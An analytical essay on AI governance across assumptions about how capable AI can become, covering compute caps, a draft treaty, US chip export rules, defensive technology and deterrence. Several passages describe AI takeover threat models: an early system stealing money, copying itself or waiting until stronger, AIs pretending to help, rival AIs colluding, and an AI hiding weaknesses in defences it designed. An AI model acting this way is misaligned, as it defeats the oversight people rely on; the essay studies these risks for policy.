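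Compute still determines how many systems each developer can run, and large numbers of human-level systems could be dangerous in themselves. So if the ceiling is low, it makes more sense to limit the compute used to run AI than the compute used to train it. Such a limit would also weaken over time, because algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better algorithms alone make running a fixed AI workload about 3 times more efficient each year, so a cap measured in FLOP would allow about 700 times as many copies after six years. But everyone benefits from that efficiency, so a group with a thousandth of the world's chips could still run only about a thousandth of the world's AI systems. Pilz and colleagues similarly note that large developers near a ceiling could defend against misuse by running more or faster systems. They are less hopeful about fields such as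 biotechnology, where attacking may be much easier than defending.

If the ceiling is high, the leaders stay ahead, and a government can keep monitoring the world's most capable systems by watching a few companies. This is the best case for compute governance, but it doesn't prevent others from eventually gaining any particular capability. If a system at the leader's present level could help someone build a biological weapon, the small developer could still train one in 6.3 years. By then the leader's systems would be far better, which might help with defence if people could control them.

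A strict cap on computing power takes away some of the leading developers' advantage. It stops them from using more compute while smaller developers grow towards the legal limit, so while it lasts, it has much the same effect as a low ceiling on machine intelligence. A government that only wants to monitor the frontier can let the leaders pull ahead, but one that thinks the next system could escape human control has to stop them, even though this narrows their lead.

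### Progress on fixed hardware

A high ceiling also leaves more room for software to improve without new chips. In the statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, software adds about 0.3 points a year to a system's capability score even if training compute stays fixed, and fivefold growth in compute adds about 0.27 points. Freezing training compute would therefore roughly halve the pace of progress if software kept improving at its usual rate.

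Software progress could also speed up once AI takes over AI research. In most simulations of Davidson and Houlden's model, effective compute grows at least a thousandfold within a year on the same chips, enough for a training run of $10^{23}$ FLOP to do what took $10^{26}$ a year earlier. At that rate, a cap that allowed training runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP would fail within the year.

However, researchers may need a lot of compute to find better algorithms. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. They report that the largest advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that nobody could find them in small models and then scale them up. If that remains true, controlling chips also slows algorithmic progress.

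How much chip controls can slow AI depends partly on where software progress comes from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design that modern language models use. Genewein and colleagues instead credit many small improvements. Epoch AI suspects that most of the progress may come from better data. Chip controls are most likely to delay a breakthrough that takes huge experiments to prove. They would do much less to slow small improvements or better data, which people can often work on with modest computers.

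A compute cap would probably slow software progress without stopping it. Its supporters therefore have to decide whether to restrict research as well.

### A treaty that limits research

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 would restrict research. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no approval. The ban would cover even models trained with somewhat less compute than DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Many developers of existing models have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can take them back. The agreement would therefore prohibit training any existing model further with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

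Within 120 days, every country would have to move clusters with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. This supports the training limits because someone with a smaller, secret cluster could break them only very slowly. Running constantly at full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and about two years to perform $10^{24}$.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as chips. Ordinary progress would gradually make the chip limits ineffective, as the erosion table shows. A breakthrough could do so suddenly. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. A completely different kind of AI might also need far fewer chips. Their restrictions cover model designs, training algorithms, and the selection and generation of training data, with exemptions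 for safe narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

To enforce this, they rely partly on there being few people with the right skills, which they estimate at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had been doing forbidden research. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run in writing.

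Restrictions on research are much harder to enforce than restrictions on chips, since someone can have an idea without leaving a trace. But they could help a lot even if many people broke them. If they slowed efficiency gains from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.3, the compute needed for a fixed capability would take almost nine years to fall to a tenth, instead of two. It would then take about 18 years before a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could match one of $10^{26}$ FLOP today.

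The plan gets weaker once AI can do the research itself. Interviewing every human expert reveals little if a few chips can run hundreds of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues want to stop before then, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive. It may already be too late, since the leaders of several AI companies think AI has begun to accelerate its own development. An agreement signed now would probably have to cover both training and running AI from the start.

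### The American rule on remote access

No country has adopted anything like the MIRI agreement, but the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around this by renting chips in other countries' data centres. A new US rule closed much of this loophole on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to circumvent the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

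Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US export rule on remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers need a licence for these chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, and applies to linked data centres as well as single ones. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

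An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Even running constantly at full speed, that many chips would take more than four years to complete a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. But like any other threshold, this one will become less effective over time. If efficiency triples each year and the threshold stays fixed, in two years the same number of chips could match that training run in under six months.

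It is too early to see the rule's effects, but Chinese developers seem worried. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has already missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, and the rule could push the release into 2027. But the delay so far is partly due to American companies' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, so it will be hard to separate the rule's effect from theirs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from both the chip restrictions and the safeguards.

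Chinese developers are also trying to make do with fewer chips. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If so, better software has already made up for part of the shortage.

In late 2025, after three years of export controls, Scher and colleagues estimated that Chinese developers were six months behind American ones. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. At the recent pace of growth in effective compute, that would increase the American lead from about 3 times to about 6. A few extra months could matter if the ceiling on machine intelligence is high and the leaders use the time for safety work, but they matter less if the ceiling is low, because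 Chinese developers would eventually reach the same level.

These gaps are also a rough guide to how far open models trail the frontier, since the best models with downloadable weights are mostly Chinese. An open release lets people use a model without training it. The small developer in the earlier example would need 6.3 years to train a system as good as the leader's present one, but might download something similar in well under a year. Limits on training therefore protect people from a dangerous capability only until a developer whose model has it publishes the weights or has them stolen. The small developer would still need chips to run the downloaded model, so limits on running AI would continue to matter.

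## Defensive technology and resilience

Once people can download a dangerous model, safety depends partly on how well society can withstand its misuse. Several proposals would therefore speed up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and rapid vaccine development. The proposals differ in how capable they assume the strongest attacker will be, so how well each would work depends on how high machine intelligence can go.

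### Three proposals and the attackers they expect

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make defending easier than attacking without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. Secure software, clean indoor air and tools for checking claims would make these harder. (The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration.)

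Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies this to a scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. He suggests that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and simple boosts to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut spread 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 15 others when nobody is immune, so the measures would bring that number below one and measles would die out. But a germ three times as contagious would still spread, and an AI might be able to design one.

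Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic if one AI gets very far ahead of all the others. His argument also explicitly assumes local security forces that the leading AI doesn't control, defences that it can't hack all at once, and enough independent information for people to see that they should defend themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the rest stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the lead widens. Another difficulty is that developers train their models in similar ways on similar data, so if the leading AI has bad goals, the second-best one may have them too.

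Narayanan and Kapoor expect a weaker attacker, namely people using AI against other people who have equally good AI. They favour resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong, and sort the policies for it into four kinds:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building the capacity for good policy, for example through technical expertise in government and transparency from AI companies
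- preparing specific defences, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and its regulation widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They describe the first three as "no regret" policies that help however AI develops. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. "No regret" is slightly too generous, because money spent on early warning can't also pay for treaty inspectors. But the regret is probably small, and these policies should appeal to people with very different views about how high machine intelligence can go.

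Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up specific uses of AI, including forecasting, negotiation, treaty verification, safety research and screening for dangerous viruses. People could collect training data for these tools, write tests for them, or persuade AI companies to give the tools more computing power. Even a small speed-up could matter if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. If AI will be able to design a new virus 24 months from now and detect one 26 months from now, bringing detection forward by three months means it arrives first. One team can speed up a tool by itself, whereas a pause usually needs wide agreement.

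Forethought suggests that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus now on AI tools that could help reduce it. The proposal depends on AI becoming good enough to help while people can still trust it. Some of the tools could also do harm. Tools that improve coordination, for instance, might help a small group seize power.

### Three ways a defence can fail

As attackers become more capable, defences fail in different ways.

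| What the defence does | Examples | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the attacker's costs | Patching software, screening DNA orders, stockpiling medicine | The attacker can eventually afford the cost |
| Keeps pace with the attacker | AI that monitors other AI | The defender's AI falls too far behind, or people can't trust it |
| Relies on a proof or a physical limit | Encryption, verified software, computers with no network connection | One of its assumptions is false, or the attacker finds a way round it |

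Like limits on computing power, defences that make attacks more expensive weaken as AI improves. If a defence makes an attack 100 times as expensive, and each year AI lets attackers do 10 times as much for the same money, then an attacker with a fixed budget who could previously only just afford the attack can afford it again after two years. But if the ceiling on machine intelligence is so low that attackers can only ever become 30 times as efficient, that attacker can never afford it again. Measures that would only delay attackers under a high ceiling can therefore work permanently under a low one.

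Some defences work only if the defender's AI is not too far behind the attacker's. Buterin wants people to have AI that helps them resist manipulation, so that a brilliant persuader faces "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". This might be enough, since it is often easier to spot a trick than to invent one. Defenders can also catch up if machine intelligence has a low ceiling and the leading AI stops improving, but if the ceiling is high, the gap can keep growing until the analyser is useless.

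Only a defense based on a proof or a physical limit could hold against any intelligence, and only if its assumptions are true. Engineers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something important. Buterin accepts that human intentions are hard to write down, but he thinks it is much easier to specify that no intruder may take control of a machine that keeps people alive. Even a perfect proof doesn't stop an AI from bribing someone who has the password.

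There may also be dangers that no defence can stop. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe often depends on existing defences. For example, a disease that would devastate one population may hardly affect an immune one. But some recipes might be ruinous whatever the defences, and the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them. Nielsen thinks self-replicating machines that spread out of control are a plausible example, but considers a cheap way to make a black hole implausible. If such recipes exist, a higher ceiling on machine intelligence makes it more likely that AI will find one.

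### Cryptography as a test case

Cryptography shows both how strong a defence based on mathematics can be and how it can fail. A good cipher forces anyone without the key to do an impossibly long calculation. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible values. An attacker with 16 orders of magnitude more computing power could offset only about 53 of those bits. The remaining 203 would require more than $10^{60}$ guesses.

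Greater intelligence helps break encryption mainly by finding a faster method. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, Westerbaan (2023) wrote on a forum about new encryption standards that cryptographers only hope that breaking their systems takes a minimum amount of work, and that they have been wrong before. But he added that unless a much faster method exists, "even future AI won't make a difference".

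In July 2026, AI found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, in which some problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which the company's researchers found with its model Mythos Preview. The model worked on it for about 60 hours (The Hacker News, 2026). The attack cuts the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, about 67 million times fewer. The estimate for the middle version fell from $2^{150}$ steps to $2^{108}$, which is still impractical.

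HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. The newsletter Qtonic Quantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after Anthropic published the attack, though the designers had known about the attack since June. No deployed system was at risk, because HAWK was only a candidate standard.

The Hacker News reports that the attack still takes exponential time, so the work multiplies as the problem gets larger, and that Anthropic said it doesn't extend to lattice cryptography in general. According to Qtonic Quantum, the researcher who posted the attack said it doesn't affect ML-DSA, an American standard for signatures that also relies on lattices. Anthropic also found a new way to attack a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but this doesn't affect systems in use either.

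Cryptographers usually respond to a better attack by making keys longer. That would help much less if AI found an attack that took quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. In a simplified, hypothetical example, an exponential attack on a problem of size 512 might take $2^{512}$ steps, and a quasi-polynomial one $2^{81}$. Doubling the size to 1,024 raises these to $2^{1024}$ and $2^{100}$.

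An assumption behind a cipher can fail suddenly and for everyone who relies on it. The HAWK case went well partly because the company that found the attack told the designers, whereas an attacker could have kept it secret.

Defenders can reduce this risk by combining two systems that rest on unrelated assumptions. If each has an independent 5% chance of containing a fatal shortcut, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. One cipher, the one-time pad, doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. It combines the message with a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. To an attacker without the key, every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so no amount of intelligence helps. But both sides must share the key in advance and keep it secret, which is impractical for most purposes.

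### Attackers with ordinary AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use AI. This is plausible if the terrorists' AI is no better than what defenders can get, because a terrorist who learns from AI how to make a virus still needs a laboratory.

A defence only helps if people use it. AI makes neglecting defences more dangerous, because attackers can try every weak target instead of choosing a few. It is hard to say how much this has mattered so far, since Narayanan and Kapoor find that researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI.

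Even good records of attacks couldn't show how well defensive measures would work against an AI that outmatches every institution. The records include only attacks that somebody noticed, and a far more capable system might use methods nobody has thought of and leave no trace.

### When both sides invest more

AI will help both attackers and defenders find flaws in software. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both sides put in more effort. Suppose a system contains $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and fixes $D$, each at random and neither more than $N$. The attacker can expect to end up with

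$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

flaws that the defender has missed. These are called zero-days. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Extra effort by both sides favours the attacker at first, because the two rarely find the same flaws, but later favours the defender, who eventually fixes nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where defenders with enough troops can hold the whole front.

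In this model, a low ceiling could be worse for computer security than a high one. If AI levels off when it can find half of the 100 flaws, the attacker keeps 25 zero-days indefinitely, whereas AI that can find them all leaves the attacker with none. But this assumes that attacker and defender put in equal effort. If the attacker's AI finds all 100 and the defender's finds only 50, the attacker has 50 zero-days. The model also leaves out the new flaws that people and AI add when they write more code.

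Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for software flaws already tend to favour defenders. Buterin expects that developers will eventually find flaws before releasing their software, but he accepts that a superintelligent flaw-finder available only to attackers would do a lot of damage in the short term. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect ambiguous. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

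More investment doesn't favour defence in every field. Defenders win in the end only if they can cover every possible route of attack and full cover stops the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship can do this against missiles, because its interceptors would get in one another's way. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each has a 90% chance of hitting, then on average one missile out of 10 gets through, but 100 out of 1,000 do. They leave engineered diseases for later work, so their results don't show whether more investment in biology would eventually favour defence.

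A partial shift towards defence can leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because then they need expensive arms to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are more likely but shorter and less destructive. The model doesn't cover an AI that wants to take over, but it is a reason to be careful about defences that only partly work.

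### The most dangerous stage

A similar pattern may apply to AI safety as a whole. A safety tax is the extra effort needed to make a system safe, beyond the effort needed to make it capable. One argument is that this tax is highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent AI, and lower for systems that are less or more capable.

AI systems at about human level have few ways to cause a global catastrophe. They would find it hard to gain independent power or run a secret laboratory, and an AI company that expected such attempts could look for them. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers may know how to design minds that are safe without constant supervision. They will also have had a lot of practice with dangerous systems, and the risks may be clear enough for governments to agree on precautions.

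In the middle stage, the danger is serious and methods are still immature. This is also when AI is most likely to speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Capabilities research may speed up more than safety research, because developers can usually measure gains in capability but often can't measure gains in safety.

If the ceiling on machine intelligence is well above this stage, the main task is to get through the stage safely. It then makes sense to prepare protective tools and political agreements beforehand, and to use the first trustworthy systems for safety research. If the ceiling lies within this stage, the world will never reach the strongly superintelligent systems that were supposed to make safety easier, and people will have to live with dangerous AI for as long as they use it.

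If AI stopped improving at the most dangerous level, researchers could still keep learning about it. With decades to study systems of roughly constant ability, they might bring the safety tax down. Defences that make attacks harder would also last longer. A ceiling at this level therefore favours steady spending on defence and maintenance, while a much higher one favours a concentrated effort before and during the transition.

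The argument for a falling tax is weaker than the argument for a rising one. It depends on people keeping control and learning during the middle stage. If moderately superintelligent systems only pretend to help, their successors could be even more dangerous. A completely new kind of AI could also make the earlier lessons useless.

### Defence when the ceiling is high

Defence can be useful even if AI can eventually outmatch all of humanity's institutions, because no AI starts out that powerful. An early dangerous system might run in one company's data centre and need to steal money, copy itself elsewhere or get someone to make a biological virus for it. Secure computers and careful DNA suppliers would take away some of these options.

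The system would then have to act with worse odds or wait, and waiting is risky for it. If its developers have a 5% chance of catching it each month, they have a 46% chance of catching it within a year. They might also replace it with a newer model. Buterin adds that if an AI already holds a powerful position, a high chance of even partial failure could deter it from attacking at all. But a patient AI might wait until it was stronger, so such deterrence may only postpone an attack.

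The time gained could be short. If AI makes ten years of progress in one, a defence that would have lasted two years lasts about ten weeks. This matters most for people who expect the limit of machine intelligence to be high and AI to approach it quickly.

Buterin accepts that defences may not arrive in time, so he suggests ways to slow AI down. He would make people liable for harm done with AI, and perhaps the owners of hacked equipment too, to encourage them to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover all such chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army. He regards this as a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in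 five years.

None of this would stop an AI that was already far ahead of everything else, or one that had designed the defences and hidden weaknesses in them. Defenders who expect a high ceiling for machine intelligence therefore have good reason to secure data centres, laboratories and power grids early, while they can still check the work themselves.

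## Measures that help under one ceiling and harm under the other

Securing power grids and laboratories is useful however capable AI becomes, but some other measures help under one ceiling and harm under the other. If the ceiling turns out to be low, a government that trained treaty inspectors has wasted only their salaries, while one that put the world's best AI in the hands of two companies may have created a dangerous concentration of power to prevent something that could never have happened.

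The difference affects how confident a planner needs to be. Suppose a measure does good worth $B$ in the high-ceiling world and harm worth $H$ in the low-ceiling one. It is worthwhile if the credence in a high ceiling is above

$$\frac{H}{B+H}$$

If $B$ is 10 and the only loss is 0.5 in wasted money, the threshold is about 5%. If the measure instead causes a harm of 5, the threshold is 33%. The budget also limits how much money can be wasted, whereas a harmful measure does more damage the better people carry it out.

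Spreading bets is also harder when measures that help under one ceiling do harm under the other. A community can sensibly divide its people between the two possibilities if the work for one is merely useless under the other. But if half campaign to restrict powerful models and half campaign to release them, they will spend much of their time undoing each other's work.

### Restricting access to powerful models

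Governments can restrict access to AI by licensing developers, controlling exports or forbidding companies to publish weights. If the ceiling is high, this keeps the most dangerous systems with a few developers whom officials can watch. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restriction might help contain a superintelligence, but they expect it to make things worse if AI is an ordinary technology. With fewer models available, many applications rely on the same one, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the companies' own researchers have enough access to study the models' safety properly. Restriction also concentrates power, which is dangerous if the ceiling is low because the main threat is then people using AI for their own ends. Open models reduce these risks, but if the ceiling is high,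 they let dangerous systems spread to developers whom officials cannot watch.

A dispute in June 2026 illustrates both sides. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic at first released its Mythos model only to selected infrastructure companies, so they could find and fix their own weaknesses. On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Three days later, Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using either model, as Kahn (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

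For someone who expects a low ceiling, this is a single point of failure, because one letter took a leading defensive tool away from all its users for over two weeks. Someone who expects a high ceiling might find it reassuring that a government could switch off a worrying model so quickly. Nobody can do that with published weights because, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out, developers lose control of them on release.

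The Stimson Center worries that restrictions draw money and attention away from making computer systems more secure. The US administration had proposed cutting $700 million from its cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. The restrictions may not stay effective long enough to justify diverting those resources. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) cites a British government estimate from July that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Even so, a few months are valuable if defenders use them, and the Stimson Center allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

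The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI beyond anyone's control would help governments respond to surprises. If officials wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorist groups after an attack, they could do it more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a fair point about deliberate control, but Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that a failure spreads further in a centralised system.

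The group's better reply is that governments don't have to choose between open models and corporate power. It expects corporate AI to become dangerous long before open AI does, so it would focus on limiting what large companies may build. A treaty under which the United States and China both slowed AI development would reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk from misaligned AI. danielms (2026) likewise argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that stopping development at the frontier doesn't require a ban on open models, though the author works for a company that serves them. A restriction is most likely to help under one ceiling and harm under the other when it limits who may use AI but lets the leading companies keep building it.

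Whether wide access helps also depends on what the AI can do and what goals it has. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes spreading technologies that favour defence and restricting those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. It puts virus design in the second group, because a virus can spread before anyone develops a cure. So a planner who is sure of a low ceiling might still restrict models that are good at virology. Wide access also stops helping if the AI has the wrong goals. The AI Futures Project imagines American and Chinese systems, each meant to guard against the other, making a deal with each other instead.

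A government may also be able to tell in advance when a measure will switch between helping and harming. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, people from both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until it can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that AI wouldn't be a normal technology if it reached that level within the next decade. Officials can test for these abilities, at least roughly, without knowing how much further AI could go.

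### Accidents that serve as warnings

Preventing accidents seems good under any ceiling, with a possible exception that *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, calls the Crucial Scenario. In 2030, an AI becomes able to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts AI development. By 2040, companies have built a system that gets past the old safeguard and destroys humanity. If the earlier AI had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time.

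Under a low ceiling, the second system can't exist, so preventing the accident saves a city and loses nothing. Under a high ceiling, the accident can appear to save more lives than it takes. Suppose the city has 100,000 inhabitants, its destruction would raise the chance of a lasting ban by 1 percentage point, and a ban would lower the chance of extinction by 10 points. With 8 billion people alive, the accident would save 8 million lives in expectation. On these numbers, a planner who thinks a high ceiling is more than 1.25% likely should let the accident happen.

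The calculation leaves out other effects the safety technology might have. In the Crucial Scenario, the technology is useless by 2040. But if it, or what people learned while building it, lowered the later risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million lives too, and there would no longer be a case for the accident. The accident might also make a ban less likely, because frightened governments could hand AI to their armies and race each other to develop it.

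There is also a moral objection, since the people in the city never agreed to die so that others might change their minds. Anyone who allowed their deaths would have to keep it secret, and if the truth came out, people would stop trusting safety researchers, including their calls for a ban.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend more work on "accident leveraging", which means making it more likely that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban on dangerous research. They don't say that people should let any particular accident happen. They think an accident is most persuasive if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't have avoided it with a small change to the system. They also suggest that people who favour this approach may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents.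 That suggestion faces the same moral objection, but publicising near-accidents doesn't. Publicising them would also weaken the Crucial Scenario, since a prevented disaster can still be a warning if people hear about it.

Accident leveraging can do harm if the ceiling is low. The Three Mile Island meltdown of 1979 injured nobody, yet it badly set back nuclear power in the United States. A similar reaction to a minor AI accident could deprive people of useful and fairly safe technology. It is also hard to predict which accidents will provoke a reaction. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, but countries still allow most of the machines that cause it.

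### A climb to Armageddon

A more sweeping argument applies to safety measures in general. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety measures may work like the chalk. The argument has four premises:

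1. AI will eventually have a serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

The second premise depends on the ceiling. Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people, and that number doubles each year as long as AI keeps getting more dangerous. Suppose also that the first failure comes after five years without a safety measure and after ten years with it.

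| When AI stops getting more dangerous | Deaths without the measure | Deaths with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| After 7 years | 320,000 | 1.28 million |
| Not within 10 years | 320,000 | 10.24 million |

In the first row, AI has stopped getting more dangerous before either failure, so the measure gives people five more years without a disaster. The argument doesn't apply there. It also weakens at the other extreme, because once a failure would kill everyone, a later one can't kill more people. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne concede in a footnote that a maximum level of damage would limit how far the argument applies, though they add that an AI might do worse things than kill us. The argument is therefore strongest when the ceiling is high but AI is still some way from being able to destroy humanity.

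On these numbers, a safety measure could still be worthwhile in the bottom row if it had at least about a 97% chance of preventing failure altogether. The three philosophers doubt that safeguards can be that reliable, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and devices. Safety also takes precision, while almost any clumsy use of great power can do damage. AI could help improve the safeguards, but if safety and danger grow together, the danger will sometimes exceed what the safeguards can handle, and the later this happens, the more harm it will do.

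Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also consider an objection to counting only the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but you should obviously do it. They reply that with AI, nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. The second point repeats the argument about warnings and has the same weaknesses.

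The biggest gap in the argument is that it assumes AI's power will inevitably keep growing. Five extra years are useful if researchers or governments spend them finding a way to stop that growth. For planners who expect a high ceiling, the argument is a good reason to ask whether a safeguard mainly encourages companies to deploy more powerful AI, but not a good reason to leave AI unsafe. If a safeguard does have that effect, they should combine it with a limit on how powerful the AI may be.

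### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start with espionage and then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or model weights. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. They think the world is already close to this situation because large data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect.

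Threatening to attack a rival's AI project makes sense if the rival's lead would be decisive, or if the rival might lose control of an AI that could kill everyone. A standoff could then postpone superintelligence while states worked out how to inspect each other's projects. If the ceiling is low, an attack would risk war to prevent the rival from gaining only an ordinary advantage.

Suppose leaders consider a rival's decisive victory exactly as bad as a war, and an attack on the rival's project has a 50% chance of stopping it and a 10% chance of starting a war. They should attack only if they think the project is more than 20% likely to give the rival a decisive advantage. If the attack has only a 10% chance of stopping the project, they should not attack, however likely they think that advantage is.

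Leaders act on what they believe about the ceiling, though, so a low ceiling doesn't keep anyone safe if leaders think it is high. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case in which an American project pulls ahead of China's and stays under control, but never produces superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi points out that deterrence works only if every major power takes superintelligence seriously and believes that its rivals will act. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb. Zvi also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project by some months. Sabotage may become less effective as AI takes over more of the work and checks it for errors.

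Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably reply to the danger of war that states can make the standoff safer. States could agree on what counts as a dangerous project, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors confirm that a site runs only everyday services. Most of these measures would also help under a low ceiling, because they would stop a state from attacking a harmless project by mistake. Governments can therefore adopt the inspections without committing to the attacks.

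### Racing to be first

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead also motivates racing. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, says his main concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. If the ceiling is high, it could matter enormously who develops highly capable AI first.

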